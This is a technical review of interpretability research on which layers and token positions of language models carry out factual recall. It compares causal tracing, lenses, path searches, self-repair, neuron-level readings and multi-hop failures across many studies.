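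The probe may be detecting the element rather than its atomic number. In the middle layers, a probe was able to read an element's group (its column in the periodic table) equally well whether the prompt was about the group or the atomic number, so the state there seems to carry broad information about the element. In later layers, the group became harder to read unless the prompt was about it. A probe could also score well by memorising each element's atomic number if prompts about the same element appeared in both the training and the test data.

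The probe's accuracy in the later layers depended on the wording of the prompt. It fell when the model was about to write a word such as "The", as after "What is the group of Mg?", and fell much less when the number itself came next.

When an answer has several tokens, the depth also depends on which token the researcher traces. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the first token needs the most layers on average, while later tokens appear at much shallower depths. This makes sense because once the model has written "New" in answer to a question about the largest American city, "York" is easy to predict. The paper also finds that early layers tend to promote common words, which later layers replace with words that fit the context.

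### The estimates side by side

Depth in the table is the layer number each study reports divided by the model's total number of layers. Some studies count layers from 0, so differences of a few percentage points are not meaningful.

| Study and model | Position | Method | Criterion | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hochman and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Subject | Freezing the state | Answer unchanged (average) | 14% |
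| Hernandez and colleagues, GPT-J | Last subject | Linear map | Edits work best (range over relations) | 0–39% |
| Hernandez and colleagues, GPT-J | Last subject | Linear map | Map gives the right sport | 25–61% |
| Meng and colleagues, GPT-2 XL | Last subject | Causal tracing | Peak recovery | 31% |
| Lei and Cooper, Llama 3.1 70B | The word "element" | Inserting a constructed state | Output near the intended number | From 25% |
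| Gurnee and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Various | Jacobian lens | Top words name relevant concepts | 38–92% |
| Meng and colleagues, GPT-2 XL | Answer | Restoring attention outputs | Peak recovery | 67% |
| Geva and colleagues, GPT-2 XL | Answer | Inspecting attention weights | Head links subject to answer | 50–94% |

Most of the variation in depth estimates comes from the token position at which they are measured. Estimates at the subject fall mainly in the first 40% of the network, and those at the answer position fall mainly in the second half. Both can be right for the same fact, since the subject's state has to form before attention can use it. Estimates for GPT-2 XL alone include depths of 31% and 67%.

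Lei and Cooper's 25% is only an apparent exception. They intervened at the last token of the prompt, but that token was effectively the subject. The prompt was "In the periodic table, the atomic number of element", and the state they inserted at "element" stood for a particular element. They built this state from the positions of other elements in the periodic table, without using the target element's own hidden state. With their best geometric layouts, over 70% of the model's answers were within 2 of the right atomic number.

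The difference between Hochman et al. and Geva et al. is harder to dismiss. If the subject's state is ready at 14% of the model's depth, much of what the attribute rate measures in later layers is unnecessary for the answer. In a test similar to freezing, Geva et al. gave later attention sublayers an early copy of the subject's state, taken from layer 20 or below, and extraction became up to 50% less frequent.

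The two tests use different criteria, which may explain much of the gap. Geva and colleagues required the attention output to rank the answer first, whereas Hochman and colleagues required only that the model's final output stay the same, so MLPs at the answer position could complete the computation. The tests also used different models, and GPT-2 XL is much older and smaller than Llama 3.1 8B.

### Do other models follow the same pattern?

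In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models, with 100 facts for each. At the last subject token, early layers mattered in every model family. Restoring early MLP outputs had the largest effect in most GPT and Llama models. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect, concentrated around the fourth layer. Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen stores facts more in attention than in MLPs.

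Further tests by Choe and colleagues make their conclusion doubtful. They restored the subject's state in Qwen 2.5 1.5B but kept either the MLPs or attention at their corrupted values in the layers where each had its most concentrated effect. Holding the MLPs removed 84% of the recovery, while holding attention removed only 8%. They argue that information can bypass a blocked attention layer through other layers. When they instead set five neighbouring attention outputs to zero, the model's state did lose many related words.

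Early attention could well matter more in Qwen without storing any facts. Restoring its output at the last subject token may only repair a name that the noise had damaged, and causal tracing alone can't distinguish that from recalling a fact.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* also found some early attention effect in Qwen2.5 7B, but the early MLPs were still the main site. The paper then traced diffusion models, which start from a row of masked tokens and fill them in over several steps. For these models, it used the first masked token as the answer position.

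In a diffusion model, every token can attend to every other token, so the first token of a name could also gather information from the whole name. The early site was still at the last subject token, as in ordinary models, and the late site was at the answer position. Dream, one of the two diffusion models, started from Qwen's weights and could have inherited this pattern. LLaDA, the other, was trained from scratch, so it is better evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on one-way attention. Both diffusion models had weaker, more spread-out peaks than the ordinary models they were paired with, even for facts on which the paired models were equally confident.

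Many recent open-weight models are mixtures of experts, which replace the single MLP in each layer with many smaller ones, called experts. A router chooses a few experts for each token. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* added noise to the subject and restored the combined output of the chosen experts at the answer position, one layer at a time. The selected layer was 44 of 48 (92% of the depth) in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 19 of 32 (59%) in Mixtral 8x7B. In Mixtral, layer 21 did slightly better on new facts, so layer 19 is only part of a broader band.

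These results fit a late site at the answer position, but they can't show whether the models also have an early site at the subject, because the experiment didn't include patching there. In Qwen3, a single expert accounted for about half of the layer's average effect. The same expert's output from a prompt about another fact gave no recovery, so the effect was specific to the fact. But restoring the expert's original output never made the right answer the model's top prediction. In Mixtral, no single expert stood out, although the pair chosen by the router worked better than other pairs.

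### In which language does the answer appear first?

If a prompt asks in French for Merkel's mother tongue, the model should answer "allemand". A lens may show "German" several layers before "allemand", so a researcher who tracks only the French word could conclude that the answer forms later than it does.

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) applied the logit lens to four models as they wrote text in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and checked whether each word's English equivalent appeared in the intermediate layers. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, which was trained on the most languages. In Aya and Llama, English equivalents appeared mostly for nouns and verbs and rarely for small grammatical words.

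Most of this text did not involve factual recall, but other studies traced facts directly. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) found that the English answer ranked first on average at layer 21, and that the answer in the prompt's language overtook it only in the very last layers. In *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025), both answers rose in rank together at first, then the English one fell while the other kept rising.

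The early rise of both words suggests a shared representation of the answer that isn't yet a word in either language. The English word could still rank first because this representation lies closer to the output head's directions for English words. Schut and colleagues have somewhat stronger evidence that English has a special role. When they steered the models towards a topic, vectors derived from English sentences generally worked better than vectors from sentences in the output language.

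Language seems to make much less difference to where the model processes the subject. Schut and colleagues traced facts about capital cities in English, German, Dutch and French, and the effects appeared in similar layers. They also blended the hidden states from an English and a Dutch prompt about the same capital. The model was generally about as accurate with the blended states as with the unblended ones, which suggests that the two languages share much of the representation.

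### Using depth to correct answers

If facts arrive late, the change between an early and a late layer might reveal the right answer. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, turned this idea into a way of generating text. At each step, they apply the logit lens to a set of earlier layers and choose the layer $M$ whose predictions differ most from those of the last layer, $L$. They then divide the last layer's probability for each token, $q_k^{(L)}$, by the earlier layer's:

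$$\hat{p}_k \propto \frac{q_k^{(L)}}{q_k^{(M)}}$$

Only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's final probability are eligible. Otherwise, a very unlikely token could be chosen because its probability had risen from almost nothing to slightly more.

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Washington State, and take some invented numbers. The last layer gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.5 and "Olympia" 0.4, while the earlier layer gives them 0.5 and 0.05. Dividing the last layer's probabilities by the earlier layer's gives 1 for "Seattle" and 8 for "Olympia". After these ratios are rescaled to sum to 1, "Olympia" is the most probable answer, at 0.89.

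Chuang and colleagues based the method on a pattern they saw in LLaMA 7B. When the model wrote names and dates, such as "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", its predictions kept changing in the highest layers. For grammatical words and words copied from the question, its predictions settled around the middle layers.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, DoLa raised the share of probability on true answers from 40.6% to 63.8% for LLaMA 7B and by 13 to 22 percentage points for the three larger LLaMA models. On a stricter measure, how often the model's top choice was the true answer, the 7B model improved from 25.6% to 32.2%, while the larger models changed by about one point or less.

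Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) retested DoLa on ten models in *Steering off Course*. They found that the original scoring summed the log ratios without first converting them to probabilities, which can favour answers because of their length. The table gives the share of probability on true answers under the corrected scoring, using the DoLa settings that gave each model its best result on the stricter measure.

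| Model | Without DoLa | With DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 41% | 52% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 37% | 52% |
| Llama 2 7B | 43% | 44% |
| Llama 3 8B | 49% | 49% |
| Mistral 7B | 48% | 48% |
| OLMo 7B | 40% | 40% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 58% | 51% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 63% | 46% |

Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues think that DoLa fails because true and false answers don't emerge at different depths. With the logit lens, they found that both kinds of answer had very low probabilities in the early layers, and that these probabilities began to rise sharply at the same layer. If the earlier layer in the Washington example gave both cities 0.001, the ratios would be 500 and 400, and "Seattle" would still rank first.

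This explains why contrasting layers often doesn't help, but not why it helps some models. The shared rise also appeared in LLaMA 7B and Pythia, the two models that gained the most.

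## Is a fact recalled at one layer or along several paths?

The sufficient layer for the Merkel prompt is 9, which means that processing at the subject's positions can stop there. This doesn't show which of the earlier layers contributed to the answer, so Hochman and colleagues search below that point for a smaller set of layers that can still produce it. They call such a set a path.

### Searching for a path

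The search uses two operations on the subject's hidden states, covering all the tokens of the name. Let $x_\ell$ be the state that layer $\ell$ receives at the subject, and $y_\ell$ the state it outputs. Locking at layer $\ell$ is the freezing test that defines the sufficient layer:

$$x_j \leftarrow y_\ell \quad\text{for all } j>\ell$$

The second operation, isolating, tests whether the answer needs the layers outside a candidate path $\alpha_1 < \dots < \alpha_k$. It uses a counterfactual prompt, here the one about Bill Gates:

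$$x_\ell \leftarrow \begin{cases} e & \text{if } \ell=\alpha_1\\ y_{\alpha_{i-1}} & \text{if } \ell=\alpha_i \text{ and } i>1\\ \tilde{x}_\ell & \text{if } \ell<\alpha_k \text{ and } \ell \text{ is not on the path}\end{cases}$$

The first layer on the path receives $e$, the embeddings of "Angela Merkel", and each of the path's other layers receives the output of the one before it on the path. The skipped layers receive $\tilde{x}_\ell$, the states from the Gates run. Attention at later positions can read the subject's states in every layer, so these replacements keep any information about Merkel from reaching the answer position through the skipped layers.

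A 32-layer model has more than four billion possible subsets of layers, so Hochman and colleagues use a greedy search that skips as many layers as it can at each step.

1. Locking shows that the sufficient layer is 9.
2. The search tries to send Merkel's embeddings straight into layer 5, with Gates's states in all the layers below. The model answers "English", so this jump fails.
3. The same jump into layer 4 gives "German", so layer 4 joins the path.
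4. The search starts again from the output of layer 4. The furthest it can jump is layer 8, with Gates's states in layers 5 to 7.
5. The search stops when locking the output of the newest path layer gives "German", or when it reaches layer 9.

A jump counts as successful only if the model answers "German" both with and without a lock at layer 9.

Hochman and colleagues ran this search on two models, using 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each. They used only prompts that had a single-token answer and that the model answered correctly. The table also includes the alternative paths from a second search, described below.

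| | Llama 3.1 8B, primary | Llama 3.1 8B, alternative | Qwen3 8B, primary | Qwen3 8B, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 32 | 36 | 36 |
| Average sufficient layer | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Average path length, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Average skip | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

The paper's title describes factual retrieval as non-contiguous, which fits Qwen much better than Llama. Primary paths skipped at least one layer for 78.6% of the prompts in Qwen but only 33.1% in Llama. On average, a Llama path used 4.9 of the 5.6 layers up to and including the sufficient layer (the paper counts layers from 0).

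A better-supported finding is that very few facts need only one layer. Hochman and colleagues conclude from this that the weights of several layers store each fact together, which goes somewhat further than the evidence. Some of the layers on a path probably combine "Angela" and "Merkel". A path with four layers that assemble the name and one that recalls the language would look the same as a path with five layers of recall.

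Saynova and colleagues found that a model can answer many CounterFact prompts by guessing from the name, so the average sufficient layer may also be too low for facts that the model has to recall. For some prompts in both models, though, the sufficient layer was as late as 15 or even 20.

The type of fact made no consistent difference. Finding a continent sometimes took fewer layers than finding a headquarters, but the ranking of relations differed between the two models and between primary and alternative paths. In Llama, the sufficient layer came somewhat later when the subject preceded the relation, as in "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is". Qwen showed no such difference, and the sample was small. The delay in Llama may arise because the state at the name is computed before the model reads the relation, and so must hold information for any possible question.

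### Is the sufficient state enough by itself?

Locking leaves everything below the sufficient layer intact, so other positions may already have received useful information from the subject's earlier states. To check this, Hochman and colleagues combined the state from the sufficient layer with states from the counterfactual run in several ways. The table shows how often the model then failed to give the right answer on primary paths.

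| States at the subject's positions | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal path, then the other subject's states above the sufficient layer | 99.50% | 99.40% |
| The other subject's states up to the sufficient layer, then the sufficient state | 44.50% | 56.05% |
| The sufficient state on the path and above it, the other subject's states in skipped layers | 34.45% | 53.20% |
| The sufficient state in every layer | 37.00% | 62.65% |

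The first row shows that the model almost always needs Merkel's state above the sufficient layer. The second shows that this state often isn't enough. "Sufficient" therefore means only that the subject needs no more processing if the earlier layers have already run on the right name.

The failures in the second row have two possible causes. The answer position may depend on information it normally gets from Merkel's earlier states, or information about "Gates" in those states may have interfered with the answer. The second cause can't fully explain the failures, because the test in the last row puts no counterfactual states into the run and still fails for more than a third of the Llama prompts. But that test also sends a nearly finished state into the first layers, which don't normally receive one, and this mismatch may cause some of its failures.

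In a separate test, the researchers checked whether each layer on the path only transforms the subject's state or also has to pass information to later positions. They gave the layer counterfactual input but restored its normal output at the subject. If the model still gave its original answer, later positions didn't need information from Merkel's state in that layer. For 50.1% of the primary paths in Llama and 63.8% in Qwen, at least one layer had to pass information on. These paths were longer, averaging 7.4 steps in Llama compared with 4.4 for the rest.

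About 15% of all paths needed this transfer as early as layer 0. Hochman and colleagues did not expect this, since the attribute should not have formed by then. Later positions may be receiving parts of the name and recalling something about it with their own MLPs. If so, the model also recalls the fact outside the subject's positions, and a trace limited to those positions would miss part of the process.

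The model also seems to recall many facts without first reaching a state that Patchscopes can decode into the subject's name. Along the primary paths, Patchscopes recovered the subject's full name at some layer for only 12.9% of the Llama prompts and 9.1% of the Qwen prompts. The test was strict, though, because the decoder had to write out every token of the name.

### Alternative paths

Hochman and colleagues looked for a second path by repeating the search without requiring it to end by the sufficient layer. This let the search jump much further ahead, as long as the remaining layers still produced the answer. It found a different path for 80.1% of the prompts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen.

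Two paths counted as different even if they differed at only one layer, but the averages suggest that most differed by much more. In Llama, the alternative paths ended about nine layers later than the primary ones. For about a third of the prompts in each model, the first part of the primary path also worked when joined to the last part of the alternative one.

The alternative paths give some support to the idea that tracing hardly predicts where edits work because of redundancy. Hochman and colleagues propose a slightly different explanation, that an edit succeeds by changing a step the fact has to pass through, wherever the model stores the fact.

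The depth of the alternative paths depends heavily on the test. In a second version of the test, the skipped layers received the latest state on the path instead of Gates's states. The primary paths hardly changed, averaging 5.88 steps in Llama instead of 5.91. But the alternative paths ended at layer 17.73 on average instead of 13.93, and they used layers 27 to 30 much more often. The researchers suggest that when Gates's states are present, the model has to compute Merkel's language early enough to outweigh them, and that without them the greedy search leaves this computation to later layers.

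A greedy search also misses many combinations, and this one used only two end points, so the models may well have more paths than it found. A more serious concern for tracing is that models may not use the alternative layers in an ordinary run. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence they do, and that these paths could be useless leftovers from training. The same doubt applies, to a lesser degree, to a primary path that skips layers. Layer 4 can process Merkel's raw embeddings when layers 0 to 3 are skipped, but in an ordinary run it receives a state that those layers have already changed.

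### When later layers compensate

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured self-repair, in which backup components make up for damage, in a 32-layer version of DeepMind's Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters. For 1,209 CounterFact prompts, they used two measures of how much each attention or MLP sublayer matters at the answer position.

A sublayer's direct contribution is how much its output adds to the logit of the model's preferred token when sent straight to the output head. A damage test replaced that output with one from another prompt and measured how far the logit fell by the end of the run. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, although it ought to be at least as large, because the replacement removes that contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

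The later layers had made up part of the loss. In one example, after the researchers replaced the attention output of layer 18, attention in layer 20 contributed much more than it had in the intact run. Some late MLPs normally lower the logit of the preferred token, and after the damage they lowered it less. If the replacement output contributes nothing itself and the final rescaling stays fixed, then

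$$\text{fall in logit} = d_\ell - \sum_{j>\ell}\left(d'_j - d_j\right)$$

Here $d_\ell$ is the direct contribution of the damaged sublayer. For each later sublayer $j$, $d_j$ is its contribution in the intact run and $d'_j$ its contribution after the damage.

Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. If an attention sublayer there added 2 to the logit of "German", removing it would lower the logit by only 0.6, because later sublayers would add back 1.4. Someone who relied on the damage test would credit the sublayer with less than a third of its contribution.

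This error is smaller for the last layers than for the middle ones, because the last layers have almost nothing after them that could compensate for damage. A plot of damage by layer can therefore make a fact appear to depend more on late layers than it does. Geva and colleagues' attention knockouts could also understate some effects because later layers compensate, although blocking several neighbouring layers at once removes some of the nearest backups.

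Direct contributions can instead make attention output look more influential than it is, if a late MLP always cancels part of what attention adds. Early layers can also be essential despite a direct contribution close to zero, because later layers build on their output.

It is unclear why a model would learn to repair damage that never occurs in normal use. One earlier suggestion was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself occasionally breaks components, which makes backups useful. They tested whole layers at the answer position, so the alternative paths at the subject may have a different cause.

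### Many weak contributions

Even in an undamaged run, the answer may not come from any single component. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8B. It found several kinds of component at the answer position that each raise the logit of "Italy" for a different reason. Many of these components would not be enough on their own to make "Italy" the top answer.

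In the invented example below, neither the subject nor the relation gives the right answer alone. The components that respond to the subject favour "Rome", and those that respond to the relation favour "Spain".

| Contribution to the logit | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the subject, "Colosseum" | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |
| From the relation, "country of" | 2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Total | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

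Chughtai and colleagues separated the two sources by using the fact that an attention head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to. They passed each position's share through the model's output head separately and compared the contributions from the subject and the relation. A subject head contributes, on average, more than ten times as much to the right answer through the subject's tokens as through the relation's tokens. For a relation head, the ratio is reversed, and mixed heads fall between the two. MLPs at the answer position behave much like relation heads and promote many possible answers of the right kind.

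Subject heads extract the same attributes whatever the question. For example, one still promotes "basketball" on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads promote a range of countries or sports regardless of the subject. Patching the strongest relation heads did not reduce performance on average, which suggests that these heads depend little on the subject.

In the additive account, much of the selection happens only when the model adds the contributions together, whereas in the three-step account, attention selects the one fact that matches the relation.

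The contributions also come from different layers. In Pythia-2.8B, a relation head in layer 13 promotes both sports and countries, a subject head in layer 17 extracts several kinds of facts about countries, and another subject head in layer 22 extracts basketball. A lens would show the right answer becoming the top prediction at whichever layer puts it ahead, even if that layer adds no more than the others.

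A patching experiment can miss the relation heads' contribution. If it measures the logit of "Italy" minus that of "Spain", their effect largely cancels out because they raise both logits. Patching from a prompt about a Spanish landmark also hides their effect, since the relation is the same in both prompts.

The evidence comes from a small, handwritten set of prompts, and the researchers counted the model as correct if the right answer was among its top ten tokens. They found early signs that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. Because they measured direct contributions, their results don't show how much worse the answer would be without each head. The additive account is a plausible explanation for why no single layer stands out, but it isn't yet clear how well it describes much larger models.

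### Is a distributed fact unreadable?

If recall involves many components, a researcher might still understand it by reading each one. The smallest natural unit in an MLP is a neuron. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe it, each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by how strongly the neuron is active. The output of an MLP is then a sum over its neurons:

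$$m = \sum_n g_n\, w_n$$

The vector $w_n$ is the same for every prompt, and only the activation $g_n$ changes. A researcher can therefore apply a lens to $w_n$ once and see which words the neuron promotes or suppresses.

In the first part of the same work, Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are distributed but still readable. For example, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has a meaning that is easy to read but isn't specific to one fact. It promotes "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords.

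Someone may have to change more neurons than matter in a normal run, because other neurons could compensate for the first few changes. Finding related concepts is also a weaker result than reading the fact itself. A trace of the Merkel prompt might find neurons for Germany, languages and politicians, but many other German politicians would activate the same ones. The link from her name to this combination is specific to Merkel, and a list of what each neuron means doesn't explain how that link works.

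Other recent work also supports using neurons to analyze models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split hidden states into more interpretable parts. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that short descriptions can capture what neurons do.

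The number of neurons may be a bigger obstacle to tracing a fact than the difficulty of interpreting them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number grew about twentyfold. A single fact may need far fewer neurons than these figures for general text prediction, but a trace could still be too long for a person to follow, even if every part of it is readable.

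It can also be possible to understand how a model stores a distributed fact without being able to interpret its individual neurons. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) build an MLP that stores a chosen list of facts without training. They fill its first matrices with random numbers and calculate the last one from a formula. When the MLP receives the vector for "France", its output matches the vector for "Paris" better than that of any other stored answer. With random input weights, a neuron need not correspond to any recognisable concept, but Garcia and colleagues know exactly how the MLP stores each fact because they chose the formula. Nobody has such a formula for a model that learned its facts from text.

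## What do the traces show when the model answers wrongly?

Suppose a model completes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "French". At least four failures could cause this error, and each should leave a different trace.

| Failure | Expected trace |
|---|---|
| The model never learned the fact | No method finds "German" at any layer |
| It recalled the fact too late | A state the answer depends on forms after the layers that needed it |
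| It recalled the fact and then overrode it | "German" leads in the middle layers, then "French" overtakes it |
| It holds the fact but doesn't express it | A classifier reading the hidden states prefers "German", but the output doesn't |

### Did the model ever learn the fact?

Failing to find "German" in a trace is weak evidence that the model never learned it, because decoders miss a lot. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) instead used a behavioural test on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model usually gave the right answer after reading the article up to the point where the answer appears. They counted it as known only if the model usually got each of four further questions right, two of which asked for the subject instead of the answer.

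GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they couldn't recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly. The test exaggerates the gap somewhat, because a model had to succeed on only one of two tasks for a fact to count as stored, but on all four questions for it to count as known. Even so, these models seem to fail to recall facts much more often than they lack them. Smaller models had stored fewer facts, so missing knowledge is a more plausible explanation for errors in the smaller models that most tracing studies use.

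### Recalling a fact too late

Late recall is easiest to study with questions that need two facts in a row. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model can first work out that John Lennon performed the song and then recall that his wife was Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. If the model identifies him only after the layers where it could have recalled his wife, it may fail even though it has learned both facts.

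Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation on six models in *Hopping Too Late*. They removed questions that a model could answer without the song's name or without the word "performer", since it might be guessing. They compared questions that the model got right with questions that it got wrong despite answering both halves correctly on their own. They used Patchscopes to find the first layer where the bridge entity became readable at the last subject position ("Imagine") and the first where the answer became readable at the answer position. The table gives the average layers and the results of a repair described below.

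| Model (layers) | Bridge entity readable: right / wrong answers | Final answer readable: right / wrong answers | Wrong answers rescued: patch at subject / answer position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 8.9 / 9.1 | 16.2 / 17.5 | 41% / 42% |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 7.7 / 7.4 | 16.9 / 16.9 | 32% / 36% |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 / 11.9 | 13.5 / 17.2 | 39% / 47% |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 / 29.2 | 30.7 / 35.9 | 57% / 58% |
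| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 / 4.9 | 14.1 / 13.6 | 66% / 56% |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 / 6.3 | 13.5 / 17.2 | 63% / 62% |

In every model, the bridge entity became readable before the answer on average, which fits the idea of two lookups in sequence. The evidence that a late bridge entity causes the errors is weaker. It appeared later for wrong answers in four of the six models, but only in Llama 3 8B was the delay as long as three layers. In the other two models, it appeared slightly earlier. These averages also exclude the 22% to 59% of wrong answers for which Patchscopes never found the bridge entity.

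Biran and colleagues also report that information tends to leave the subject earlier when the model answers wrongly, perhaps before the model has identified the bridge entity. They detected this partly by blocking attention and checking whether the answer changed. They counted any change to a wrong answer, but counted a change to a right answer only if it became wrong. This looser test for wrong answers could by itself explain why the information appears to leave at earlier layers.

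### Back-patching

To repair the errors, Biran and colleagues gave the early layers a second chance. Back-patching saves the hidden state at position $i$ after a source layer $s$. In a second run of the same prompt, it copies this state into the same position at an earlier target layer $t$:

$$h_i^{(t)} \leftarrow h_i^{(s)}, \qquad t<s$$

The layers between $t$ and $s$ then process the state a second time. If Lennon became readable only at layer 20, copying that state to layer 5 would let layers 6 to 20 retrieve facts about him.

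This rescued between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and position. But a question counted as rescued if any pair of source and target layers gave the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. With that many attempts, some can succeed by luck, as with Patchscopes' many target layers. If the pairs were independent, a 0.2% chance of success per pair would rescue 63% of the questions. Chance probably contributes less than that, but measuring how much would require a baseline.

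A suitable baseline would make the same number of attempts with patches that shouldn't help. For example, copying states forward instead of backward would still disturb the run, but it would skip layers instead of repeating them. Patching in a state from a question about another song would test whether the state's content matters. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses a similar control, inserting the same states at a random place outside the written reasoning steps whenever it patches the tokens of a step.

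Under the same rule, the models still scored 100% with back-patching on the questions they had already answered correctly, but this means only that at least one pair of layers preserved each answer.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence that the upper layers may be unable to do the second lookup. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts and on two-step questions that combined some of them. The model learned to answer new two-step questions if their second fact had been used as a second step in training. Otherwise it failed, even though the bridge entity formed correctly by layer 5.

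Zhang and colleagues found that, for facts the model had seen only on their own, the upper layers had learned to output a finished answer but not to look anything up. In these failures the bridge entity appeared at the usual depth, but the layers there couldn't use it. When they built the model to run the same layers twice, it could answer all the kinds of two-step question they tested.

*Back Attention* (2025) found a hint of late processing in pretrained models. It patched hidden states on questions that chain two relations between people, such as the mother of someone's spouse. In Llama 2 7B, the position of the first relation accounted for 5.43% of the measured importance when the model was wrong and 1.66% when it was right. In this model and two other Llama models, the difference came from that position's upper layers.

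### Do later steps always form in later layers?

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, question whether models work through the steps in order. They applied Patchscopes to two- to four-step questions that GPT-J or Llama 3 8B answered correctly. For Llama 3 8B, they counted how often the final answer became readable at the answer position before the first bridge entity became readable at the last subject position.

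| Steps in the question | Questions where both became readable | Final answer readable first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37% |
| 3 | 185 | 46% |
| 4 | 116 | 70% |

Liu and colleagues infer that a model recalls facts at several positions in parallel. The wording near the end of a question can directly suggest an answer before the model has worked out every bridge entity. They compare this to intuition. Attention in deeper layers then extracts the answer from whatever the model has recalled. On this view, the step-by-step order is the most common pattern but not the only one.

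The averages support this less than the counts do. For two-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the first bridge entity became readable at layer 4.61 on average and the answer at 10.11. In GPT-J, the first bridge entity became readable before the answer on average for questions of every length. The clearest reversal was for four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, where the answer became readable at layer 4.24 and the first bridge entity at 5.61.

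Some of that reversal may be noise. Patchscopes often produces common names, such as country names, when it decodes a very early state, and many answers are common names. Liu and colleagues checked for this by discarding the 90% of outputs that least resembled the question. The answer then appeared at layer 5.76 and the first bridge entity at 5.93, so the gap nearly disappeared.

An early readout also doesn't show that the model uses the answer at that point. To test whether it does, Liu and colleagues copied corrupted states into clean runs. In GPT-J, damaging early states near the end of the prompt hurt the answer more than damaging the subject's states. In Llama 3 8B, it hurt much less, so this model, which has the clearest reversal, seems to depend little on the early signal.

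These results cast doubt on a strict layer-by-layer order for long questions, but it remains a reasonable description of most two-step ones. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) did find that models look up one bridge entity after another through the layers, but those models were specially trained on such questions and may work differently from ordinary ones.

Liu and colleagues propose that wrong answers come from weak early recall rather than lateness. When a model knew each individual fact but failed the combined question, the entities from later steps were less often readable at all. Liu and colleagues suggest that back-patching helps by strengthening early recall. Both accounts predict that back-patching will rescue some answers, so those rescues aren't evidence for one over the other.

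Their comparison also includes cases where the model lacked some of the knowledge and failed one of the single-step questions as well. In these cases, the entities from the first steps were readable at the subject much less often.

### When the subject is in a picture

When a vision-language model is shown a picture of the Perito Moreno Glacier and asked which country the glacier is in, it must first recognise the glacier and then recall that it is in Argentina. Many such models combine an existing language model with an image encoder, joined by a small network that converts image vectors into a form the language model accepts.

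In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) compared 14 vision-language models with text-only models that received the subject's name instead of a picture. They kept only pictures whose subject the model could name. Eleven of the 14 still recalled fewer facts from pictures. LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, scored 19%, compared with 30% for the language model inside it. Gemma 3, which was trained on images and text together from the start, showed no loss.

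Tracing suggests why some models answer less accurately from pictures than from text. In the text-only models, Venhoff and colleagues found the two familiar sites, one in the early layers at the subject and one in the later layers at the end of the prompt. Three LLaVA models had only the late site when they answered from pictures. Classifiers trained on these models' hidden states couldn't reliably identify the pictured object until the middle-to-late layers. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lose little or no accuracy with pictures, the classifiers did well at every layer.

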